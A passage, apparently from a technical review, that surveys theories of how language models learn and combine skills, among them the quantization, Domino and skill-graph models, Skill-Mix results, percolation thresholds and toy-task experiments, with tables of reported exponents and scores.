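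Gradient clustering doesn't solve this problem, because it works only on tokens that the model already predicts well. A model that lacks a skill has no internal machinery for the method to detect, so the method can estimate only the frequency of skills the model already has. Applying the method to a larger model could reveal the frequency of a skill that smaller models lack, but only after the larger model has learned that skill.

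The loss curve's exponent does not show which skill has which rank. An ability that matters in practice probably consists of many quanta. According to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a task improves gradually if its quanta are spread across the ranking, and suddenly if they are close together or if the task needs only one. Forecasting the whole ability would then require knowing which quanta it uses and the frequency of each.

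### Dominoes and overlapping skills

Even when a skill's frequency is known, when it is learned depends on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were proportional to 1/frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

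The explanation lies in how the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, uses the gradient. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient, so a rare skill, which contributes little to the gradient, improves slowly. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the changes. SignGD, an extreme version of Adam, changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction of each change. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill determines almost all the directions. Once the network has learned it, the skill contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The next skill then determines the directions, and the network learns it in full-size steps.

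The Domino model idealizes this by assuming that the network learns skills strictly one after another and that each takes the same time. The network therefore finishes the k-th skill after a time proportional to k, rather than k^(α+1) as in the quantization model, and the exponent for training steps becomes α instead of α/(α+1). If α is 0.34, as Hoffmann's parameter exponent would suggest, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The published Chinchilla value of 0.28 is closer to the quantization model's prediction, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 0.37, which is closer to the Domino model's. For a skill ten times rarer than one the network has just learned, the quantization model predicts ten times as much training and the Domino model about 5.6 times.

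Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask sparse parity experiment with four settings of Adam. For the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two models' predictions, and they shifted somewhat with the settings. A developer who calibrated τ with one optimizer and then switched to another could therefore mispredict when a skill will appear.

Their Geometry model drops the assumption that skills are separate. Each skill is a direction in the space of all parameters, and the network's level in that skill is how far training has moved the parameters in that direction. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions must overlap, and learning one skill can help or harm another. In simulations with 10 parameters and up to 100 skills, the network failed to learn some skills, became worse than random guessing at others, and sometimes improved at a skill and then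 declined.

Overlap also changes the exponents. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills whose frequencies fell exactly as 1/k (α = 0). The quantization and Domino models both predict a parameter exponent of 0 in this case, but the Geometry model gave about 0.34, the same as Hoffmann's value. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the simulation contains no text and no real network. Still, an exponent of 0.34 could come either from separate skills with frequencies that fall as 1/k^1.34 or from overlapping skills with frequencies that fall as 1/k. A skill of known frequency would be at quite different places in the list under these two explanations.

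### One formula for parameters and data

Michaud's 2026 restatement of the theory, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, treats the number of quanta as a joint function of the number of parameters N and the number of unique training tokens U. Xu and colleagues write the resulting law as

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

With unlimited text, the second term in the brackets disappears and the reducible loss falls as 1/N^α. With unlimited parameters, it falls as 1/U^(α/(1+α)). Between these extremes, the scarcer resource matters most. This would explain why limited text raises the loss of large models more than that of small ones, since a small model has no room for the extra quanta it could learn from more text. Xu and colleagues also propose a variant, SoftQ, with one more constant that controls how sharply the limit switches from one resource to the other.

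They tested the formulas on 20 models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens of web text. In one test they fitted each formula to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the five runs with 400 million. They also fitted the formulas to all 20 of their own runs and, separately, to the earlier runs from *Pre-training under infinite compute*:

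| Formula | Fitted constants | Prediction error (nats) | Parameter exponent, own runs | Parameter exponent, earlier runs | E, own runs | E, earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 5 | 0.031 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 2.11 | 2.66 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2.32 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 2.44 |

The quanta formula had half the error of Hoffmann's formula, with one fewer constant, and SoftQ halved the error again. This is a success for the theory, although the models involved are tiny by current standards.

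A formula can evidently predict loss very well even when its fitted constants are a poor guide to the skill frequencies that a skill forecast would need. In the theory, α describes how often text uses its various skills, so it should be similar for similar text. Both sets of runs drew on the same web collection, yet the SoftQ fits give an α of 0.14 for one and 0.59 for the other. Halving the reducible loss would take about 130 times as many quanta with the lower value and about 3 times as many with the higher. In the fit that produced SoftQ's best predictions, the irreducible loss was practically zero, which can't be right for text that is partly random.

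### Prerequisites

The original model puts all quanta in a single list and treats them as independent, although Michaud and colleagues thought it might be more realistic for some quanta to depend on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) develop a model with such dependencies in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their model, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn given the quanta the network already has. For instance, computing x^8 directly may be hard to learn, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row. The network next learns the quantum with the highest p/κ among those whose prerequisites it already has.

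Tests of the theory used parity tasks, some separate and some built from simpler ones. With 64 separate tasks of equal difficulty, networks tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). The fall in total loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the fall in loss on a typical task. On one of the combined tasks, the loss dropped to a plateau when the network learned one of the task's two parts, and dropped again when it learned the other.

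In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues changed only how often each task appeared. When combined tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as the simpler tasks they were built on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When they were 5 times as frequent, networks learned most of the combined tasks without learning the simpler ones first. The order in which networks learn skills therefore depends on the mixture of training data as well as on the skills themselves, and a developer who changes the mixture between a small run and a large one may change the order too.

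Minniti and colleagues also extracted candidate quanta from a three-layer transformer that they had trained to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. Using only copies of the network saved during training, they found 13 candidates and built a simplified model from them that agreed with the original on 84.7 percent of predictions. In a finer breakdown into 22 units, those the network learned later tended to be rarer, as the theory predicts, even though the method does not assume any order. They could check the results against the short, known set of rules for naming numbers. They have not yet applied the method to ordinary text, which has no known list of skills and prerequisites to check against.

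## Skill graphs and combined skills

Most tasks of practical interest need several skills at once, but the simplest quantization model ties each token to a single quantum. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) consider texts that each need several skills. They conclude that a model becomes competent at combinations of skills soon after the individual skills, even if most of the combinations never occur in its training data. They take the scaling law for loss as given and make no assumptions about how networks learn.

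### Texts, skills and questions

The theory divides text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, and assumes a fixed set of skills behind them. This set can be very large, and nobody has to list the skills in it. It assumes that an unknown process creates each piece by drawing k skills at random and turning them into a text that a reader can understand only by using all k. Connecting each text to its skills gives a graph with texts on one side and skills on the other.

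Arora and Goyal measure understanding with cloze questions, which are multiple-choice questions inserted into the text at test time. In their example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who feared violence. A model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has a loss of 0.69 nats on this question. All of this loss is reducible, since a human reader is certain of the answer. Answering requires resolving the pronoun and understanding something about causes and what councils do.

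Arora and Goyal link their theory to pretraining by assuming that the average loss on cloze questions matches the reducible loss on ordinary text to within a factor of about 1.1. They prove a weaker result, that wherever a model's reducible loss is ε, there is a two-option question that the model answers wrongly with a probability of at most √(2ε). The question is artificial (whether the next word belongs to list A or list B), and halving ε lowers this limit by only 29 percent.

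### The theorem

A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill that it answers correctly. A mistake counts against all k skills the text requires, even if only one of them caused it, so the measure tends to understate competence.

Call a text failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. With an average loss of δ per text, at most a share θ = 2δ of texts can be failed. It's tempting to conclude that a typical skill also fails in about θ of its texts. But failed texts are not a random sample, and the mistakes may be concentrated on certain skills. The theorem limits this concentration. At least a share 1 − f of the skills have mistakes in at most βθ of their texts, provided that

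H(θ) < k × θ × KL(βf, f)

- f is the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out.
- β is the factor by which a skill's failure rate may exceed the average.
- H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), which measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts.
- KL(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which measures how unlikely it is that chance alone would produce so much concentration.

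The proof considers every possible set of failed texts paired with every possible group of skills on which the failures might concentrate. Because each text's skills are random, the failures in any one pairing are very unlikely to be badly concentrated. If this probability is still small when multiplied by the number of pairings, then almost certainly no bad pairing exists, and the result holds whichever texts the model fails.

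Take k = 8 skills per text, failures in 10 percent of texts, and a guarantee for 80 percent of skills (f = 0.2). With logarithms to base 2, H(0.1) is 0.469 and k × θ is 0.8, so KL(0.2β, 0.2) must exceed 0.586. The smallest β that achieves this is about 3.07. At least 80 percent of the skills therefore have mistakes in at most 31 percent of their texts. The same calculation for other values gives these upper limits:

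| Share of texts failed | 2 skills per text | 4 skills | 8 skills | 16 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no guarantee | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| 5% | no guarantee | 21% | 16% | 13% |

The guarantee is stronger when each text involves more skills, so Arora and Goyal infer that, at equal loss, complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text.

The theorem may guarantee little or nothing about actual models. If the cloze loss equals Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 nats, a model could fail on up to half of all texts. When k is 8, the upper limit on its failure rate for 80 percent of skills is then 115 percent, which rules nothing out. With the refitted value of 0.16 nats, the limit is 82 percent. Actual models can perform much better than these limits, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

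### Slingshot generalization

To extend the result to combinations of t skills, Arora and Goyal join texts in groups of t and count a group as failed if the model fails any text in it. A model that fails 5 percent of single texts therefore fails at most 10 percent of pairs, and 10 percent was the failure rate on single texts of the earlier model with twice the loss. Applying the theorem to pairs of skills then gives the same 31 percent limit that the earlier model had for single skills. In general, dividing the loss by t gives combinations of t skills the guarantee that single skills had before.

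"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" uses the term "slingshot generalization" for a model's apparent ability to learn more than its training examples should allow. With 10,000 skills there are more than 10^27 combinations of eight, so no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

By Hoffmann's formula, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the reducible loss. This scale-up therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so each scale-up takes about 100 times as much compute. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at individual skills. After three such scale-ups, to 10 trillion tokens and about a million times the compute, it would be proficient at most combinations of eight skills.

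However, the proof uses "combination" in a weak sense. When it joins two texts, it keeps their original questions and adds no new ones, and the two skills in a pair may come from different halves. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee by understanding two unrelated texts one after the other. Only experiments can show whether it can use two skills on the same problem.

### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed such an experiment in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each test item combines k random skills with one random topic, and the model has to write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that illustrate all k skills. The researchers themselves needed over seven minutes on average for an item with four skills.

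GPT-4 graded the answers, with a point for each skill and one each for topic, coherence and length. Each model had three attempts per item, and the best one counted. In a harsher version, a skill earned no point if the answer named it, and the researchers excluded 17 skills that are common in ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of items with full marks:

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
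|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, harsher version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Scores depend heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B scored 28 percent on combining two skills when GPT-4 graded it, but 90 percent when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 more accurate in spot checks, but human graders also disagreed widely in a small test.

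The three LLaMA-2 models allow a rough test of the theory because they share their training data. Yu and colleagues report that scores collapse at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the others. All three models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so Hoffmann's formula implies that reducible loss falls by 30 percent between the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. This should multiply the number of skills a model can combine by about 1.4. The rise from two to three fits that prediction, but the measure is so coarse that the result would fit many theories. Size was a poor guide to scores across model families, as Falcon-180B-Chat did no better than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with two or three skills.

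The evaluation was also meant to show whether models combine skills in ways absent from their training text. Let p be the average frequency of a skill in that text, q the frequency of a topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, a particular combination of k skills and a topic should appear about

p^k × q × L

times. Using RedPajama, a public collection of training text, Yu and colleagues estimated that p is at most 0.0144, q at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. For k = 5 the formula gives about 0.07, so at most 7 percent of combinations should appear anywhere in the collection. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent in the harsher version, so more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. For k = 6 the figures are 0.1 percent and 8 percent, which would make nearly all of them new.

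The result for five skills is marginal. Each score is based on at most 100 items, so the 12 percent has a standard error of at least 3 points. A later estimate, for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, raises the 7 percent to 11 percent, and GPT-4 may have trained on more. The six-skill result is much more secure, because GPT-4's training text would have to be about 50 times the size of RedPajama before the share of new combinations fell to a third. The assumption that skills occur independently is weaker, since Yu and colleagues verified it only for pairs of skills, and writers who use one rhetorical device may well use several.

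### Learning to combine

Fine-tuning can increase the number of skills a model can combine without making the model larger. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models on about 14,000 short texts, written by GPT-4, that each illustrated one, two or three skills. In these texts, 48 of the skills appeared only on their own. On tests that combined three of these 48 skills, the share of full marks rose from 4 to 37 percent for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and from 8 to 49 percent for Mistral-7B. Scores also improved for combinations of four skills, more than any training text contained. Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover this last result, because it limits combinations to the number of skills in a training text.

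Training on single skills raised LLaMA's score on individual training skills from 52 to 87 percent, but its score for pairs of them stayed near 16 percent. Zhao and colleagues infer that combining skills is itself a skill. They also found that LLaMA learned more from 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, than from 10,000 texts with only one or two skills each. This is in line with the prediction that models learn more from complex text.

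Experiments with reinforcement learning mostly agree:

- He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to edit data structures such as lists and trees. Practice on single operations gave little or no reliable gain on sequences of operations, whereas practice on sequences improved both.
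- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each of two mathematical skills after training, yet in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems beforehand learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that knew the parts but had seen no chains did not improve at all. This conflicts with an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to compose skills they already had.
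- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models generalized better to new cases when they learned the individual skills thoroughly before practising combinations.

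These findings mean that two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in which skills they can combine, and that a few thousand well-chosen examples can produce that difference. They don't refute Arora and Goyal's theory, in which every training text already combines k skills.

### Learning as decoding

In a separate line of work, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) add a learning process to the graph. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* assumes that a learner can pick up a skill from a text only if it already knows all the other skills in that text. Learning one skill may leave other texts with just one unknown skill, which the learner can then pick up, and the process continues until no such text remains. Engineers use the same procedure to repair damaged messages with low-density parity-check codes. A check that covers only one missing symbol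 reveals that symbol, which may leave another check with only one missing symbol.

Such cascades need a minimum number of texts per skill. When texts contain five skills on average, only about 3 percent contain exactly one, and learning stalls until there are roughly 2.5 texts per skill. With an average of three skills, one text per skill is enough. More complex text therefore makes learning harder in this model, the opposite of Arora and Goyal's conclusion. The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal compare texts at equal loss, while Liao and colleagues ask whether the learner gets started.

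Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, build on this in four steps:

1. A model learns concepts, which resemble quanta, from texts by the same cascade. The number of concepts it has room for is proportional to its parameters.
2. For a fixed compute budget there is a best balance. With too few texts the cascade stalls, and with too many the model runs out of room. Nayak and Varshney prove that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which is Hoffmann's rule, and which Arora and Goyal did not derive.
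3. Concepts support skills at many levels, and an advanced skill also requires simpler ones. Two skills at the same level become linked once their concepts have occurred together often enough in the training text. The model can combine any two skills that a chain of links connects, even if they never occurred together.
4. A task that needs m skills succeeds if all of them belong to the same connected group.

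Emergence comes from a standard result about random graphs. If each skill has c links on average, the share g of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−c × g)

For c below 1, the only solution is g = 0, so there is no large group. Above 1, the group grows quickly, with g reaching 0.58 at c = 1.5, 0.80 at c = 2 and 0.94 at c = 3. Accuracy on the task is at least g^m. With five skills (m = 5), this minimum is zero at c = 1, 7 percent at c = 1.5, 32 percent at c = 2 and 74 percent at c = 3. A modest increase in training text can therefore take a model from failing the task to succeeding fairly reliably.

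Plateaus arise when a benchmark mixes skills from widely separated levels. In one example, 40 percent of the questions need skills around level 20 out of 100, another 40 percent around level 60 and the rest around level 95. Accuracy rises in three waves with flat stretches between them. Nayak and Varshney read a plateau as a sign that another jump may be coming, although it could equally mean that larger models will also fail the remaining questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the model to reasoning at inference time. In this version, longer reasoning can produce a jump on a task where increasing model size alone no longer helps.

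The equal growth of parameters and data follows from the structure of the model, but the scale at which each jump occurs depends on values that Nayak and Varshney chose. They set 1,000 skills at each of 100 levels, and a required number of joint occurrences that rises from about 1 at the lowest level to about 1,100 at the highest. To compare the model with Chinchilla, they used 200,000 parameters per concept and texts of 800,000 tokens, with an average of six concepts per text. The model leaves out training time.

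### How far the assumptions hold

Arora and Goyal's proof depends on assigning skills to pieces of text at random. Without that assumption, every mistake could fall on the same few skills however low the loss became. In real text, though, skills occur in groups. Spotting a memory error occurs alongside reading code and hardly ever alongside irony. Arora and Goyal allow for this by splitting the corpus into clusters, such as news, science and code, and assigning skills at random within each. But the scaling law describes the whole corpus, and they acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how fast loss falls within one cluster.

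The theory also treats all combinations of equally frequent skills alike, but experiments contradict this. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers arithmetically. The models learned solutions that split the work evenly before those with one long chain of steps, and some chains stayed difficult even when the depth was the same. In experiments by He and colleagues, models with nearly perfect accuracy on the separate steps of a task could score close to zero when they had to carry out several branches and merge the results.

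*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for an order of learning in real pretraining by testing saved copies of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together. Tasks reached a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models (an average rank correlation of 0.81), even when the training data differed. The combined task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. Combined skills therefore tend to come later, but not by a constant factor.

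These researchers knew the component skills because they had built the tasks from them. Forecasting a particular ability requires a list of such skills, though Arora and Goyal's proof does not. Liu and colleagues could predict the learning curve of a held-out combined task from tasks with similar internal representations. But they computed those representations from correct answers, so the method needs a model that can already do the task.

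Some conclusions hold without assuming random assignment or equal difficulty. A model that fails fewer texts also fails fewer groups of texts. And since combinations of skills far outnumber training examples, a model that handles a large share of the combinations must be generalizing, regardless of the graph's structure. Both conclusions describe skills in aggregate rather than any named skill. The theorem doesn't identify the 20 percent of skills that its guarantee leaves out, and its general form weights skills by how often text uses them. Every skill that matters for finding software flaws could therefore be among the exceptions.

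Arora and Goyal's figure of 10 trillion tokens for combinations of eight skills comes closest to a forecast at a stated scale, but it names no skill and starts from an illustrative number, not a measured one. Nayak and Varshney's model could in principle predict when one ability will appear, if someone listed the skills involved and counted how often they occur together in the training text. Test scores from smaller language models could not replace that count. No large connected group of skills exists below the threshold, so a language model just short of it and one a thousand times too small may both score close to zero.

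## Toy tasks and real language models

Much of the evidence for theories of skill learning comes from toy tasks, small artificial problems whose skills the researchers chose themselves. A network that learns 500 parity tasks roughly in order of frequency shows that networks can learn this way, but not that language models do. Three things would justify carrying a result from a toy to a language model:

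1. **The assumptions hold in real text.** If the toy has separate skills with power-law frequencies, ordinary documents should draw on roughly separate skills with such frequencies.
2. **Researchers can measure its quantities in a real model.** A rule that a network needs 800 examples of a skill is no use to a forecaster who can't tell which tokens are examples of it.
3. **It predicts something that nobody used to build it.** A power law in the loss is weak evidence if the experimenters put a power law into the data. The timing of a skill that played no part in the fitting is much better evidence.

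### Predicting five skills from one

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved a simplified model of multitask sparse parity, the task that Michaud and colleagues had used to test the quantization model. In the simplified model, every skill is available from the start, and training only adjusts how strongly the model uses each one. The strength of skill k is the product of two parameters, which stand in for two layers of a network. Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the other, so almost nothing happens while both are small. They then speed each other up until the product levels off at its target. The result is an S-shaped curve:

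R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2η × p_k × S × T))

- R_k(T) is the strength of skill k after training time T, and S is its target.
- p_k is the share of examples that use the skill.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

Frequency and time enter only as a product, so a skill ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

A real network must also discover each skill. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant for each resource and fitted it to networks that learned a single skill. They then predicted how two-layer networks would learn five skills, with frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.6. The predictions matched the onset of each skill well, with some departures:

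| Resource | Constant fitted on one skill | How the five-skill networks departed from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower than with ready-made skills | Skills took longer to reach full strength |
| Data | 800 examples of the skill | Learning was more abrupt, and the first few examples of a rare skill helped less |
| Network size | 4 hidden units per skill | Results varied widely, and some networks favoured a rarer skill over a more common one |

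Under the data rule, a network should learn the most common skill (59 percent of examples) after about 1,350 examples in total, and the rarest (4.5 percent) after about 17,700. The timing rule also held for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. When the k-th most common skill had a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.9, it emerged after a time proportional to k^1.9.

The model does predict other skills from one skill, so it passes the third test within its own setting. But every example carries a label identifying which of the five problems the network must solve, and text has no such labels. Nam and colleagues leave language to future work and acknowledge that their model can't represent complex interactions between skills.

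### Combinations and thresholds

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied combined skills in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The model learned to draw objects one property away from the training set after about 20 passes through the data. Its ability to draw the small blue triangle, two properties away, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

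Their explanation is that a combination needs all of its parts. Suppose a network has a probability p of learning each basic skill at each step, independently of the others. The probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1 percent, a single skill has a 63 percent chance after 100 steps, and a combination of five has a 10 percent chance. After 300 steps, the chances are 95 and 78 percent. The combination therefore starts later and rises more steeply. However, the number of steps needed grows slowly with the number of skills. Reaching a 50 percent chance takes 69 steps for one skill, 204 for five and 269 for ten.

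Independence fails even in some of these experiments. A model that had seen no small objects except triangles drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix this. With photographs of faces, where the three properties were gender, smile and hair colour, the model learned the combinations only partly in the expected order. It learned one new combination before the ones in its training set, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the larger number of women in the photographs.

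In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) use a different toy task and give a formula for the point at which a model starts to generalize. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A grammar fixes the word order, and further constraints determine which properties suit which entities. For instance, a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small GPT-style model to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences containing given words.

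The model began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. After about 1,000, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. After roughly 10,000, it began to infer which descriptions suit which entities, including pairs absent from its training data. Scores on unscrambling sentences and on writing sentences with given words rose shortly after the model learned the structures these tasks depend on. Lubana and colleagues therefore use "emergence" only for cases in which several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure they share.

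To explain the last transition, they draw a line between an entity and a property whenever the two occur together in the training data. If the model has seen that men walk, that men are tall and that lawyers are tall, a chain of lines connects lawyers to walking, and the model can infer that lawyers walk. As in Nayak and Varshney's graph of skills, a large connected group forms only above a threshold number of lines, an effect that physicists call percolation. For E entities and K properties, the threshold is at about

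√(E × K)

lines, which here is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible pairs.

The formula implies that quadrupling the number of properties, K, should double the training needed to reach the transition. When Lubana and colleagues varied K, the point at which the model learned which descriptions suit which entities shifted as predicted. This tests how the transition moves but not where it lies, because the number of training steps per line is unknown. The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences was delayed much more. The training it needed grew in proportion to K^1.5, so quadrupling the properties meant eight times as much training. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their theory predicted when the model would learn a structure but not when it could use that structure for a task, which forecasters would need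 to predict to warn of a dangerous capability.

### Hidden breakthroughs in the loss

Language models provide some support for the idea that smooth loss conceals separate gains. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such gains without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

1. Find directions in the space of all parameters along which the loss curves most sharply, and discard those along which training does not reduce the average loss.
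2. For each token, calculate how much of the change in its loss comes from the network's movement along each direction.
3. Within each direction, group the tokens whose losses change in a similar way over time. Each group is a candidate skill.

Because one token can belong to different groups in different directions, the method can handle tokens that draw on several skills. Such tokens were the main difficulty when Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in Pythia.

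Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position (hundreds, tens and so on) but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the group with the most carrying, only 51 percent of the digits involved it, compared with 97 percent when the digits were grouped with POLCA. POLCA forms groups in many directions, which gives it more chances to produce a very pure one, but the second direction alone gave a group with 90 percent.

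They then applied it to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along some directions, the loss fell for one group while it rose for another, so skills must sometimes interfere with each other.

These results are better evidence that skills are separate than that networks learn them suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when the loss curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The method also needs frequent saved copies of the model and a lot of computation, so they have tried it only on small models. Like gradient clustering, it can detect only skills the model has already learned.

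### The order of learning

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues found a similar order of learning across larger models. The rank correlation was 0.87 between two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on a mixture with much more code than the other.

The agreement depends on what counts as learning a task. The main results count a task as learned at 80 percent accuracy. When Liu and colleagues instead used 80 percent of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and to 0.08 for the least similar pair. They suspect that a weak model can reach 80 percent of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is plausible, and a fixed level of performance is also the relevant measure for a warning. But the tasks ranged from copying a string to multi-step arithmetic, so part of the correlation may only show that models learn easy tasks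 before hard ones.

The evidence that combined tasks come no earlier than their parts is also fairly coarse, because Liu and colleagues tested about 20 saved copies of each model and counted a combined task as being in the right order if it appeared at the same copy as its parts. Knowing the parts was also not enough to forecast the combination. The average error in predicting a combined task's learning curve was about 24 percentage points using simple tasks alone, compared with about 11 using both simple and combined tasks.

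### Skills that need other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the parity task so that its subtasks are no longer independent, because they call that independence one of the task's main limitations. In their version, a model must determine whether an odd or even number of bits are on. Four simple tasks each cover four particular bits, and a combined task covers all 16.

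Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they saw five times as many examples of it. The combined task's frequency in the training data therefore could not predict when a network would learn it, because the other training data determined whether the network could learn it at all.

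The effect is extreme because the parity of 16 bits is almost impossible to learn directly. Minniti and colleagues used easier combined tasks, and their networks could skip the simpler tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show effects as strong.

They also tested whether networks store different skills in different neurons. They trained networks on two unrelated groups of parity tasks and removed the neurons that mattered least for one group. After a little retraining, the networks could often still partly perform the other group's combined task, so the same neurons had served both. The overlap varied greatly with the random seed.

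The result for a real language model was similar. Michaud and colleagues removed neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python code to specialize it in Python. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. Their method of choosing neurons was simple, and a better one might work better. A skill can also be distinct without having its own neurons, for example as one of the directions that POLCA is designed to find. But the quantization model assumes that every skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, and nobody can count those parameters if skills share them.

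### The case for simple models

Defenders of toy models reply that a toy is useful if it isolates a mechanism it shares with language models, even if the two differ in most other respects. Okawa and colleagues compare their diffusion models to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists use to generate hypotheses to test on human brains, but they warn against applying their findings directly to large models. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* that the solvable model's slow start and rapid growth should carry over to deep networks, because their layers multiply one another just as the model's two parameters do. They argue that this should hold even though the model leaves out almost everything else.

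They also explain why a model with separate, ready-made skills can behave like a network whose skills are neither separate nor ready-made. If one skill is much more common than the next, the network finishes learning it before learning much of the next, so the two hardly interact.

This explanation works better for five skills than for the thousands that language would require. With frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.6, the second skill is a third as common as the first, but the 1,001st is only 0.16 percent rarer than the 1,000th. A network would therefore learn many rare skills at the same time, and they would have many chances to interact. Dangerous capabilities probably depend on such rare skills.

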